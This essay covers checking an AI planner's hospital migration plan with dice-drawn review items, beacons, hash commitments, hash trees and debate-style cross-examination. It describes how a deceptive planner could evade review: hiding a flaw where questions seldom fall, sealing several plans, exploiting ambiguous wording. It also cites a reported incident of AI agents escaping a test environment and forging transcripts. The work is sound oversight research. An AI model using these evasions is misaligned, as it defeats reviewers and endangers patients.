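1. Staff list everything the plan must achieve and number the items. One item might be "Every drug allergy that staff typed in by hand appears in the new record."
2. The hospital files a copy of the plan that the planner can't alter, together with the list and a copy of the old records.
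3. The reviewer draws an item. For a list of 100, two ten-sided dice are enough, with 00 standing for item 100.
4. The reviewer asks the planner which instructions and records show that the plan satisfies this item.
5. The reviewer compares the answer with the filed plan and the old records, and rejects the plan if the answer is wrong or the plan doesn't satisfy the item.
6. The reviewer repeats steps 3 to 5 until the plan has passed a number of checks that the hospital set in advance. If time runs out first, the reviewer rejects the plan.

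Throughout the review, the reviewer keeps the draws and the running results where the planner can't see them.

The draw has to come after the plan is on file, because a planner that knew the drawn items could get those right and neglect the rest. Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, in *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection*, similarly advise election officials to produce the seed only once nobody can change the results. Officials should also settle the numbering beforehand, so that nobody can argue later about which ballots a number refers to. Even partial knowledge, such as knowing that the selection method favours some items, may defeat an audit.

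The list must not depend on the planner's answers. Suppose the reviewer started with 100 items and added one for every detail the planner mentioned. The planner could add 100 harmless items by talking at length about backups, which would halve the chance that the dice land on allergies. If the reviewer built the whole list from the planner's answers, the planner could keep a topic off the list by never mentioning it.

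In Zhang and colleagues' work, the organiser writes the list from the schedule, but the hospital would do better to write its list from its old records and rules. A list that staff copied from the plan would omit whatever the plan omits, and drawing items from the list cannot reveal a flaw that violates none of them.

If the reviewer keeps the draws private, the planner can't prepare answers that are accurate but hard to check. The planner also can't tell which questions came from the dice, which matters if the reviewer wants to ask some of her own.

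### Mixing dice and suspicion

An expert reviewer who has just heard a suspicious answer will want to pursue it, even if a random draw would pick a different question. Zhang and colleagues' construction allows this. Before each question, the reviewer privately chooses at random between two ways of selecting it. With probability λ, she draws a random item from the list. Otherwise, she asks about whatever she suspects most. If λ is 0.5, she can toss a coin to choose.

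Let ρ be the chance that a random item exposes the flaw in a false claim when the reviewer makes no mistake, and let *c* be the minimum chance that she carries out a check correctly. The calculation conservatively assumes that the questions she chooses herself never expose anything. A check is then certain to count against a false claim only when the lottery calls for a random item, the item exposes the flaw, and she carries out the check correctly. A false claim therefore passes each check with probability at most 1 − *c*λρ.

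Suppose ρ is 0.01, *c* is 0.9, and the hospital wants to accept a false claim at most 5% of the time (δ = 0.05). As before, the plan must pass 332 checks if every question is random. If half are random, the false-pass bound rises from 0.991 to 0.9955, and the plan must pass 665 checks for the evidence value to reach the required 20. The table gives the number of checks for other values, with *c* and δ unchanged.

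| Chance that a random item exposes the flaw (ρ) | All questions random (λ = 1) | Half random (λ = 0.5) | One in five random (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 332 | 665 | 1,663 |
| 10% | 32 | 66 | 165 |
| 50% | 6 | 12 | 32 |

About half of the 665 checks are random, so the reviewer makes roughly 332 random checks either way.

A person has time for perhaps 20 questions. In the top row, a false claim could go undetected after that many questions up to 83% of the time with λ at 1, and up to 91% with λ at 0.5. The reviewer gains much more from raising ρ. For example, the claim "no more than 10% of patients lose an allergy" is false only if more than 10% do, so a random patient's record exposes the problem at least 10% of the time. That claim is weaker than the one the hospital wants to establish, but 32 random checks are enough to support it.

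The reviewer has to choose λ before each question and then accept the lottery's result. If she could discard a dull draw and ask about something else, her habits would shape the questions again. She should also make the random questions and her own sound alike, because Zhang and colleagues' proof assumes that the planner can't tell which kind it is answering. The easiest way is to choose her own questions from the same list and check the answers in the same way. Otherwise the planner could answer the random questions carefully and the others evasively.

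The formula leaves out most of what an expert contributes. Suppose each question that the pharmacist chooses herself has a 10% chance of being about the flawed item. In a review of 20 questions, half of them random, she finds the flaw 68% of the time, compared with 18% if all 20 are random. But the guarantee also has to cover a planner that can predict she never asks about printers and puts the flaw there. Her own questions then miss the flaw, and the review finds it only 10% of the time.

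Her own questions can also reveal that the list lacks an important requirement, since dice rolls can only pick items already on it. A question that only asks for clarification provides no evidence, but the answer may help her carry out later checks correctly. A single failed check is enough to reject the plan, whether she chose the item herself or picked it by rolling dice.

### Beacons and coin flips

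A reviewer who rolls dice alone can't prove afterwards that she followed the rolls. A randomness beacon, a public service that publishes fresh random numbers at set times, would let the hospital board check her selection. The US standards agency NIST runs one. Its *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* lists among its goals preventing auditors from biasing a selection and the people they audit from knowing it in advance. Each number has 512 bits and a digital signature, and a new one can appear every minute.

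*A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) explains how to use such numbers for an audit. The auditor first specifies which beacon and which minute's number will count, what is on the list, which program will turn the number into a selection, and what happens if the beacon fails. The hospital's program could divide the number by 100 and use the remainder to pick an item. Without a rule for failures, a reviewer who disliked the selection could find an excuse to wait for another number.

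A beacon's operator could compute numbers in advance and leak them to a planner. Kelsey and colleagues' design limits this risk by mixing in unpredictable values from outside. It also lets users combine several beacons, so that only one operator needs to be honest. Quantum Computing Report describes a newer beacon, CURBy, which takes its numbers from measurements of entangled photons, and nobody can determine the results beforehand.

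A planner with internet access can still read the numbers once they are public. If one number selects 20 items, the planner learns all 20 at once. Using a new number for each question prevents this, but in both cases the planner can tell which questions were the reviewer's own.

Two parties who don't trust each other can also produce a random result together. In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, Blum (1981) imagines a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who want to decide by phone who gets the car. In the simplest version, Alice picks a secret whole number and sends Bob a scrambled form of it that he can't unscramble. Bob guesses whether the number is odd or even. Alice then reveals the number, and Bob scrambles it to check that she hasn't changed it. Until she reveals it, only she knows whether he guessed correctly.

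If the reviewer takes Alice's role, she can keep each draw hidden until she asks the question, and later prove to the board that she didn't choose it. For a list of 100 items, she could commit to a number from 1 to 100, have her partner name another, and add the two, subtracting 100 if the sum is over 100. The result is random if either of them picked at random. If the reviewer picks numbers from habit, a colleague with dice would be a better partner than the planner, which could choose its number so that the flawed item comes up only if she picks her least favourite number.

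A party who sees the result first can also refuse to continue. In Blum's protocol, a judge enforces completion. Cleve proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (1986) that no two-party protocol can fully prevent such cheating by itself. In a protocol with *r* rounds, one party can always bias the other's result by an amount at least proportional to 1/*r*, for instance by quitting at the right moment. The hospital can avoid the problem by treating a planner's refusal as a failed check, but the board would also have to forbid the reviewer from quietly starting again.

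### Colleagues, AI models and question banks

Using several reviewers with different training may make questions harder to predict, even without dice. Gusev's finding that peer reviewers of the same paper mostly raise different problems gives this some support. But if each reviewer spends 80% of their questions on 20 familiar items, as in the earlier example, an item that none of them knows well still has only a 0.25% chance of coming up in each question, however many reviewers there are.

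The result is much better if five reviewers' specialties divide the whole list among them. With four questions each, they find a flaw in any given item 18% of the time, as often as if they chose items by dice. The hospital should therefore choose reviewers whose combined knowledge covers the whole list.

An AI model could write questions about every item in a plan within minutes, but a planner with access to the same model could run it on the plan a thousand times and count which items its questions seldom cover. A planner from the same model family might predict the questions without that access, since similar training could lead both models to treat the same things as suspicious. In most of the model pairs Zhang and colleagues report on, the prover and the verifier came from the same developer, but the tests didn't measure whether the prover could predict the verifier's challenges. A question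 writer from another developer may be harder to predict, though models trained on much the same text could still overlook the same things. It would be safer to have the AI write a question for every item and use dice to choose among them, because the planner couldn't predict which question would be chosen even if it predicted the wording of every one.

A fixed bank of questions becomes less useful each time the hospital draws on it. Suppose the bank holds 500 questions and each review uses 20 of them at random. A planner that sees every review will have seen about half of the bank after 17 reviews and 87% after 50. By then it can predict fairly well what the bank never covers. A complete list of requirements doesn't have this weakness. The hospital could even publish it, because every flaw violates some item on the list and the random draw could select that item.

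### How much predictability is too much?

Theorists often measure how unpredictable a random source is by the probability of its most likely outcome, *p*. They usually express this as min-entropy, the number of fair coin tosses that would be equally hard to guess. For a fair draw from 100 items, *p* is 1% and the min-entropy is about 6.64 bits. If a cheating prover has prepared for *B* of the possible challenges, its probability of passing is at most *B* × *p*.

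In the sum-check example, a false polynomial agreed with the true one at only one number, so *B* was 1. The check therefore works even with a fairly poor source of random numbers. If the source's most frequent number came up 5% of the time, about five times as often as it should, the prover would still get past that round at most 5% of the time.

A plan with one flawed item is the opposite case, since the planner has a good answer to the other 99. With fair draws, the bound is 99%. If *p* rises to 1/99, or about 1.01%, the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. A reviewer who picks evenly among all the items except typed-in allergies has this *p*. Her min-entropy is 6.63 bits, almost the same as for fair dice, but she never finds the flaw. In plan review, the probability of drawing the *least* likely item therefore matters much more than the probability of drawing the most likely one.

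Slightly uneven dice matter little by that standard. If a worn die cut the chance of drawing one item from 1% to 0.5%, the number of checks would double to 665, the same increase as when the reviewer chooses half of the questions by suspicion.

Rescorla (2009) warns in *On the Security of Election Audits with Low Entropy Randomness* that a seed that is too short can do more harm. Suppose a program picks 20 of the 100 items using one roll of a ten-sided die as its seed. Only ten selections are possible, and about 11 items appear in none of them. A planner that knew the program and the list could identify those items before it finished the plan. By comparison, Pennsylvania's 20 dice allow 10²⁰ seeds.

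Calandrino and colleagues suggest a way to make a long seed that nobody has to take on trust. Each participant rolls dice at home to get 50 digits and seals them in a signed envelope. Officials open the envelopes in public and combine all the digits into one seed. One honest participant is enough to make the selection unpredictable, and anyone can rerun the selection program to check the result.

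Dodis, Ong and colleagues (2004), in *On the (Im)possibility of Cryptography with Imperfect Randomness*, proved that any interactive proof has a version that works when the verifier has only a very weak random source, provided that each block of the source's output adds a little unpredictability. No fixed rule can turn every such source into even one nearly fair coin toss, so the verifier sends the raw output to the prover. A function called an extractor then combines this output with a short extra string to produce the challenge. For most extra strings, the challenge is close to uniformly random. Since nobody can tell which strings those are, the prover answers the challenge for every possible string, and the verifier accepts if more than half of the resulting conversations are convincing.

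It is much easier for the hospital to buy dice than to rely on the pharmacist's own choices. Unlike a computer, she can't check thousands of parallel conversations, and no one can guarantee how unpredictable her choices are, which the theorem requires.

Commitments need better randomness than interactive proofs do. Dodis and colleagues proved that if a sender's only source of randomness may be even slightly imperfect, no scheme can both hide the sender's message and bind the sender to it. To hide a single bit with every such source, a scheme would have to make the commitments to 0 and to 1 identical in almost all cases, and the sender could then open them either way. This matters for Blum's coin flips, where Alice has to hide her number, but not for the hospital's plan, which the reviewer is supposed to read.

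### The cost in expert time

A pharmacist may reasonably object that choosing questions by dice will waste her time on printers and login screens. The table shows what she gives up by using dice in a review of 20 questions. It assumes that her own questions would be spread evenly over 20 familiar items, that half of all honest mistakes are in those items, and that she always recognises a flaw when she asks about it. A planner that can predict which items she will ask about hides its flaw outside those 20.

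| Share of random questions | Honest mistakes found | Hidden flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 0% |
| 20% | 31% | 4% |
| 50% | 28% | 10% |
| 100% | 18% | 18% |

If the reviewer chooses half of her questions by dice, her chance of catching an honest mistake falls by only four percentage points, because she finds less and less by repeatedly asking about the same 20 items. A planner can then no longer count on any item being safe from questions. The drop is much larger if she chooses every question by dice. The hospital can use a small random share if it has good reason to think that the planner hasn't learned her habits, but that is hard to know.

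The pharmacist doesn't have to make all the random checks herself. Many only require comparing an entry in the plan with a record, which a clerk or a simple program can do. She can then spend her time following up her own suspicions and making the random checks that need her judgment.

If the list is short, the hospital should check every item instead of sampling. If each check takes five minutes, checking all 100 items takes a little over eight hours, while 332 random checks take almost 28. Sampling saves time when the list is very long and a failure would affect many of its entries. To test the claim that no more than 10% of patients lose an allergy, the hospital needs 32 random checks whether it has a thousand patients or five million.

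## What does hashing a plan before review prove?

A review by dice starts with a record of the plan that the planner can't alter. The hospital can store the whole text or only a hash of it, which is 32 bytes long with the widely used hash function SHA-256. With only the hash, the hospital can hold the planner to a plan that nobody there has read yet.

### Sealing a plan

Suppose an outside contractor's AI wrote the hospital's plan, and the contractor won't show it to anyone until the hospital has finished its questions. They could proceed as follows:

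1. The planner finishes the text and picks a salt, a random string of 32 bytes.
2. It puts the salt in front of the plan and computes the hash of the two together.
3. It gives the reviewer the hash and keeps the plan and the salt.
4. The reviewer draws her questions, and the planner answers them.
5. The planner opens the commitment by handing over the plan and the salt.
6. The reviewer recomputes the hash. If it matches the one she received in step 3, she compares the answers with the plan.

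To change the plan after hearing the questions, the planner would need two texts with the same hash, which cryptographers call a collision. The planner can choose both texts freely, so a blind search for a SHA-256 collision would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second. Older hash functions are less safe. In 2017, researchers from Google and a Dutch institute published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. A planner that could do the same with two plans could file their shared hash and choose between them later.

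The salt keeps the hospital from working out the plan from its hash. Suppose the contractor always uses the same template, and the hospital knows everything in the plan except the minute the switch begins. Without a salt, the hospital could hash all 1,440 versions in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. Short plans are just as easy to guess. With a secret random salt, the hospital would have to try each guess with 2²⁵⁶ possible salts.

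The salt needs a fixed length. Otherwise, a planner that committed to a plan beginning "Do not delete the old records" could later claim that "Do not" was the end of the salt. The hash would still match, because the bytes are the same.

Honest planners can fail the comparison too, since a single extra space changes the hash completely. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) therefore recommends converting every record to one standard form before hashing it, with fixed rules for details including character encoding, the order of entries and attachments. Without these rules, the hospital might reject a sound plan because someone had opened the file in a different word processor.

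### Opening one step at a time

Opening the commitment reveals the whole plan. If the contractor is willing to show only the steps that the reviewer draws, the planner can use a hash tree, which Ralph Merkle devised in 1979.

For a plan with eight steps, the planner hashes each step with its own salt. It then hashes the results in pairs to get four new hashes, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. The reviewer receives only the root. To open step 3, the planner hands over the step and its salt, the hash of step 4, the joint hash of steps 1 and 2, and the joint hash of steps 5 to 8. The reviewer hashes step 3 with its salt, combines the result with the other three hashes in order, and checks that the final hash matches the root. The step's number determines which hash goes on the left at each level, so the planner can't pass off another step as step 3.

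A plan with 1,024 steps has ten such levels, so an opening takes ten hashes, or 320 bytes, in addition to the step and its salt. Doubling the plan's length adds only one more hash. Each step needs its own salt because opening step 3 reveals the hash of step 4, and without a salt the reviewer could test guesses about step 4 against that hash.

Hash trees have played this role in proof theory since 1992, when Joe Kilian used one to make probabilistically checkable proofs practical to exchange. The encoded proof is far too long to send, but if the verifier asked only for the few bits it wanted to read, the prover could make up bits that pass the check. In Kilian's protocol, the prover first sends the root of a hash tree over the encoded proof. The verifier then names random positions, and the prover opens them. Silvio Micali's "computationally sound proofs" of 1994 removed the interaction by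 using the hash itself to choose the positions, as Fiat and Shamir had done. The name reflects a weaker guarantee, since convincing proofs of false claims exist but nobody can find one in a feasible amount of time.

A hash tree binds a planner to its plan in the same way, but it lacks the encoding that spreads an error across the whole text. If a reviewer opens 20 random steps out of 1,024, she misses a single flawed step 98% of the time.

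The tree is more useful for the plan's results, where the flaw in step 62 shows up in many patients' records. Suppose the planner runs the plan on a copy of the hospital's data, hashes every patient's new record into a tree and files the root. An outside auditor then draws 20 patients and compares their old and new records, without receiving anyone else's data. For the 5.6 million records that University Hospitals moved, checking each new record against the root would take 23 hashes, or 736 bytes. Because the root is already filed, the planner can't repair a record after learning which patients were drawn. The hospital would have to supply the old records, since a planner that supplied both could make them agree.

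### When a saved copy is enough

In most plan reviews, the reviewer can read the plan and save a copy. She then doesn't need a hash, because she can compare her copy with any later version word for word and see what changed. Comparing hashes would show only whether the plan had changed.

The saved copy has to be somewhere the planner can't edit it, or it is poor evidence of what the plan contained on Thursday. Brömme proposed a way to keep evidence about AI agents in response to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Brömme, outside investigators documented the agents' attempts to forge, edit or delete transcripts.

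Hashing is worthwhile when the reviewer may not see the whole plan, as with the contractor, or when someone outside the review has to confirm later what the plan contained. If a patient is harmed, the hospital's board may ask whether the archived plan is the one the pharmacist questioned. The hospital's staff could have replaced the file since then, along with any hash they kept next to it, but not a hash they had given to an outsider on Thursday. Giving the outsider the hash would have revealed nothing about the plan.

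Around 1990, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta worked out how to timestamp documents this way, and their company later printed a weekly hash in the *New York Times*. Today a hospital could use a timestamping service, a public log or a blockchain. Brömme notes that if the organisation running the agents also runs the log, outsiders still have to trust that organisation.

A timestamp shows only that the text existed by a certain time. For a review, that time must be before the questions were chosen. If the hospital registers the hash at noon and uses a randomness beacon's 12:05 number to choose the questions, the board can confirm the order without trusting anyone at the hospital.

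### The assumption behind the hash

A hash is binding only as long as nobody can find collisions. Nobody has proved that collisions are hard to find for SHA-256 or any other practical hash function. Cryptographers trust SHA-256 because many people have tried to break it and failed, and Brömme notes that NIST still approves it.

Trust of this kind has recently suffered elsewhere in cryptography. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and didn't mention hash functions, so the statement gives no reason to think SHA-256 is affected.

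They also wrote that the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. One of those standards, a signature scheme called SLH-DSA, relies entirely on hash functions such as SHA-256. That is only mildly reassuring, because a commitment needs collisions to be hard to find, and SLH-DSA's designers deliberately avoided depending on that.

The digital signatures that often accompany a hash may be more vulnerable than the hash itself. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who says he received a briefing and urges people to move away from anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. Many timestamping services sign their timestamps with one of these methods. Anyone who could forge the signatures could backdate a commitment without finding a hash collision. A hospital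 that may need its evidence in ten years could give the hash to several outsiders, or print it and have a notary date the page.

### Several sealed plans

A planner can also defeat a commitment without breaking any cryptography, by hashing several plans and revealing only the convenient one. A fortune-teller could do the same by sealing ten predictions and showing only the one that came true.

Suppose the planner writes two versions of the 100-step plan that differ only in which step is flawed, and gets a timestamp for each. The reviewer then picks 20 different steps at random. The planner answers each question from a version in which that step is sound, and chooses which version to reveal at the end. The reviewer catches the planner only if she picks both flawed steps, so the planner escapes 96% of the time, up from 80% with one version. With 21 versions, each flawed in a different step,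 the planner always escapes.

The salts make this hard to notice, since salted hashes of nearly identical plans look unrelated. A timestamping service doesn't help, because it will stamp every hash it receives.

The remedy is to allow one registered commitment per review. The hospital opens a numbered entry for the review, accepts a single hash and closes the entry before anyone draws a question. A reviewer who receives the hash directly and refuses a second one is protected without a register. The board sees only what others choose to show it, so it would need a register that also keeps abandoned reviews visible. Otherwise, the contractor could start five reviews and report only the one that went well.

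### What a match leaves open

When the hashes match, the reviewer knows that the text hasn't changed since the planner filed it. Brömme points out that a match isn't evidence of who wrote the text, whether anyone authorised it, or whether it is true. It also doesn't settle what an ambiguous step means.

A match also doesn't show that the plan is complete. A planner that keeps its plan sealed could hash a page of gibberish and then refuse to open it, so a refusal has to count as a failed review. With a hash tree, it could write only the steps it expects the reviewer to draw and leave the others blank. Random draws would soon expose a plan with many blank steps, but would probably miss one or two. Even if every step is there, the AI can still carry out a step that isn't in the plan.

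### From the approved plan to what happens

To hold an AI to its plan, a system would have to connect the approved text to the AI's later actions. Several designs from 2026 attempt part of this.

*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) describes a prototype in which an agent must get past a gateway before it acts. The agent sends the SHA-256 hash of its plan and a zero-knowledge proof that the plan complies with a policy. The gateway checks the proof in about 0.3 seconds without seeing the plan. It also rejects expired requests and any it has already accepted. The design is meant to prevent a proof made for one plan from authorising another.

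Two details weaken the prototype. It adds no salt to the plan before hashing it, so a gateway that can guess the plan can confirm the guess by hashing it. The proof also may not cover the hash computation. It shows that a set of 531 equations holds, but expressing SHA-256 in such equations normally takes tens of thousands. If the prototype computes the hash separately, the proof doesn't by itself show that the hash belongs to the plan that complies with the policy.

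Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández acknowledge a larger gap. A valid proof concerns the plan that the agent submitted, but the agent may then do something else. They write that the system would need evidence from the moment of execution to close this gap, for example from trusted hardware, and they leave this as an open problem.

Some designs check again just before the agent starts. In *WebAgents* (2026), a user approves a "Run Plan", whose hash covers the exact software package, who signed it, the chosen model and the tools it may use. If any of these no longer match, the system refuses to start the agent. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, puts a hash of an agent's tools into its digital certificate, so an agent that acquires a new tool loses its access until a person or organisation authorises it again. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only a public description,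 so a supplier could change the code unnoticed.

Both designs limit what an agent can do, but neither hash determines which actions it will choose. An agent with the right software and the right tools could still either run step 62 as written or skip it.

The hospital can close much of this gap if the plan is a program rather than a description. A system that the planner doesn't control could check the filed program's hash and then run that program. If step 62 is an English sentence that the AI interprets on Saturday night, a matching hash is much weaker evidence of what will happen.

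Even an action carried out exactly as approved can have effects that nobody approved. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, give the example of an agent that marks an invoice as paid. A database rule sends a notification whenever an invoice changes, so the approved action also triggers an unapproved message. Their system, EffectMatch, makes the change provisionally, lists everything that changed and undoes all the changes if the list differs from what the application approved. On 206 business tasks, it let every correct execution through and stopped every incorrect one tested.

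EffectMatch can do this only where it can observe every route through which a change could happen and hold the change back. It can't recall a payment already sent to another company's system, but it can stop the agent from continuing as if nothing had gone wrong.

This kind of check could catch the flaw in step 62, because the typed-in allergies would be missing from the new records. But it would work only if someone had made the list of expected changes from the old records. If the planner had supplied the list, the same allergies would be missing from it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also insist that the agent must not define the outcome the system checks it against.

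Other systems focus on recording what the agent did. *Proof of Execution* (2026) seals a task's authorisation, its effects and the material needed to replay it, including responses from websites, into one object, so that an investigator can reconstruct what happened. The system in *Right to History* (2026) keeps a tamper-evident log with hashes of each command and its output. However, the agent runs the command itself and submits the result, so if it reports a false result, the log will contain a valid hash of that result. Brömme describes the same danger for any log whose input an agent can influence, and proposes an architecture without testing it. Even a reliable record of the weekend would come too late to protect a patient with a penicillin allergy.

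### When the plan has to change

Suppose the connection to the pharmacy's computers fails on Saturday morning, and the planner wants to reorder 12 steps. If the hospital forbids any change to the filed plan, the switch between the two systems may stop halfway. If the planner can change the plan freely, Thursday's review covers little of what happens.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes a standard architecture for AI agents in which changes to an authorised plan may require a new policy check. Deciding which changes should require one is harder. An approval can also become outdated even if the plan stays the same. In the invoice example, the hospital's finance office might block the supplier an hour after approving the payment. EffectMatch makes each approval valid for only one use and ties it to the current state of the task, so the old approval would no longer work.

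*When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) goes further, with a scheme that records every input the agent saw while reasoning. An agent that orders supplies might rely on a stock count, a supplier's certificate, a spending rule and a manager's approval. A hash of the certificate will still match after the issuer revokes the certificate, because revoking it doesn't change its text. The strict version of the scheme lets the order through only if every input is still valid and unchanged. A looser version lets some inputs change if the order passes a fixed test against the current inputs. In both versions, if a change alters which approvals the order needs, the agent must stop and seal a new request. The prototype blocked every fault He and Yu introduced and added about 3 milliseconds per transaction on average.

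The strict version would be unworkable for the hospital, where nurses type in new allergies until the last minute and each entry would void the approval. The looser version is closer to what the hospital needs. A new entry should lead to a repeat of the allergy check but not to a new review of the whole plan. A sensible rule would require a new review in these cases:

- The planner wants to change a step that writes or deletes patient data.
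- Something that the reviewer relied on has changed, such as the version of the new software.
- The planner needs access that the approved plan didn't include.
- A completed step has had a result outside the limits that the reviewer approved.

Waiting 20 minutes longer for a backup wouldn't count. The planner shouldn't decide whether a change is on the list, because it could then get a harmless plan approved on Thursday and introduce the flaw on Saturday as a minor adjustment.

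A word-for-word comparison, or a hash tree if the plan is sealed, shows which steps the planner has changed. Reviewing only those steps can miss failures elsewhere. If the planner rewrites step 15 to export fewer columns from the old database, step 62 may fail even though its text is unchanged. The reviewer should therefore draw again from the full list of requirements, and the draw should be newly randomized because the planner has already seen the first set of questions.

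All this takes time that a hospital in the middle of a switch may not have. The hospital can avoid some of the time pressure by including alternatives in the original plan, such as what to do if the pharmacy connection fails, and having the reviewer question them beforehand. A few alternatives are better than many, because each one adds places where the reviewer could miss a flaw, and the reviewer still has only 20 questions. The most valuable alternative is probably a tested procedure for returning to the old system, which the hospital can use at any point without approving anything new.

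Another approach is to commit the AI to constraints instead of steps. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, illustrate this with an agent that arranges a family's trip. The agent may change its plans freely, but it may spend at most 2,000 euros, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the passport only to the consulate. Every action needs a mathematical proof that it obeys these rules, and a program called the Airlock checks the proof before carrying out the action. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints then hold even if the agent is malicious. The parties still have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the formal description of what each tool does.

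The hospital could require that no patient's new record go live until it contains every allergy in the old one. This rule would stop the switch if step 62 were flawed, whether or not anyone had asked about that step and however often the planner had revised the plan. A rule about having enough nurses on the wards would be much harder to write in a form that a program can check. Someone also has to think of the allergy rule. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes attaching similar proofs to an agent's actions, but cautions that proving that an action meets a specification doesn't show that the specification is right.

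## Can an AI change what a committed plan means?

A planner that has committed to a plan can't change the plan's wording, but it can still choose what that wording means when a reviewer asks about it, and its choice can vary from question to question.

### Five primes below ten

There are four prime numbers between 0 and 10: 2, 3, 5 and 7. A debater can claim there are five by splitting the range in two and saying that three primes lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. If an opponent challenges one of the halves, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5 for the first or 5 and 7 for the second. Either list fits the words, but the debater has counted 5 twice. Committing the debater to the wording beforehand would not prevent this, because the wording never changes.

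The hospital's plan could contain a similar trick. Suppose step 80 reads "Wipe the old server after backup". The new system needs that server's disks before the clinics open at 8 a.m. on Monday. The copying ends at 10 p.m. on Sunday, and wiping the server takes four hours. "After backup" could mean as soon as the copying ends, or after staff have restored the copy on a test machine and checked it, which takes another 12 hours.

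If the reviewer asks whether the hospital will be ready on Monday, the planner replies that the wiping starts when the copying ends, so the server is free by 2 a.m. If she asks what happens if the backup is unreadable, the planner replies that staff check it before anyone wipes the server. Either answer alone would satisfy her, but they conflict, because if staff check the backup first, the server isn't free until 2 p.m. on Monday.

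To catch this, she has to ask both questions and compare the answers. If the questions match two of the 100 items on her list, a random draw of 20 includes both only 4% of the time. An ambiguous step therefore helps a planner about as much as sealing two versions of the plan.

The planner could give both answers without intending to deceive anyone, for example if it is a language model that looks for the most sensible reading of step 80 each time.

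### Debates about an iceberg

*Writeup* describes how a team at OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019. Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving were studying debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, in which two copies of an AI argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. The team used people in place of the AIs. Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued about it in front of a judge who didn't, and one debater had to defend a wrong answer. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

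In early debates without fixed rules, the dishonest debater often dodged questions or pretended not to understand them. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate couldn't reliably tell who was right. The team then had debaters break their arguments into short claims and spend each round on one disputed claim, so that the judge had to decide only a narrow point at the end. Ambiguity became a bigger problem, because debaters had at most 250 characters to explain concepts the judge didn't know.

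One debate concerned an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" can mean the ice with or without the air, and the debater could use whichever meaning suited the part under attack. The iceberg's displacement increases only if the term means the ice alone, and that increase doesn't make the tub overflow.

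Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. A judge can't rule against everyone who is ambiguous, because honest debaters inevitably say ambiguous things too. An honest opponent can try to explain the switch, but this didn't work reliably in practice, because the explanation has to be short and the judge has to follow it.

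### Asking an earlier copy

Barnes told Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that she first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need. That was intractable, because an opponent can always ask about something that isn't on the list. A conversation with Chelsea Voss led to a better idea, which the team called cross-examination. The opponent questions a copy of the debater from just after it made the statement. A statement then means whatever the debater would have said it meant at that moment.

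Under the team's rules, the questioner picks one of the opponent's earlier statements and writes a question of at most 200 characters. A copy of the opponent, restored to the point just after it made that statement, answers without knowing how the debate continued. The questioner can do this about ten times and choose which answers to show the judge.

The team's sample debate uses primes. The honest debater asks a copy to define "between 5 and 10" with the signs <, > and =, and the copy replies that it means above 5 and up to 10. With that definition, the two halves cover the range without overlapping, but the second half contains only one prime, 7, so the claim that it contains two is false. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have objected that the halves overlap, so their prime counts can't simply be added up.

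The method works because the copy isn't told which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. If the copies all give the same meaning, the opponent attacks the part that this meaning makes false. If their answers vary, the opponent shows the judge two that conflict. A debater whose copies chose between two meanings by coin toss would have a 1 in 512 chance of answering ten questions without a contradiction.

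Barnes and colleagues thought that a debater trying to defeat cross-examination would probably be evasive. A copy of the debater, asked to choose between two meanings, might reply that neither is right. The opponent can then rephrase the question and, if the copies keep refusing to choose, quote the refusals to the judge. A debater who won't say whether a claim is true shouldn't be able to rely on that claim later.

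The hospital could use the same method if it saved the planner's state with the plan on Thursday. On Friday, the reviewer would ask a restored copy whether "after backup" in step 80 means after the copying or after the check. The copy wouldn't know whether she was worried about Monday morning or lost data, and her wording must not reveal it. If she asked "Is it safe to wipe the server right after the backup?", the copy could tell which answer she hoped for. She should also file the answer with the plan, so that whoever carries out step 80 has to follow it.

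The pharmacist may not notice that "after backup" is ambiguous, which puts her at a disadvantage compared with an AI debater. Two AI debaters would be copies of one model, so each could foresee what the other would say and would know which phrases to question. A second AI could search the plan for phrases with two readings, and the pharmacist could then ask the restored copy about them.

### Cross-examining people

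Nobody can restore a person to an earlier state, so Barnes and colleagues devised two substitutes for their debates. In the first, a debater who gets an unexpected answer about an earlier statement can take the debate back to that statement. The opponent confirms the answer, and the debate restarts from there. The debater can then attack a different point. If a debate finishes without a restart, both sides could predict every clarification they used, which is as good as having committed to them at the start. The method depends on good faith, because a debater who expects to lose could restart the debate indefinitely.

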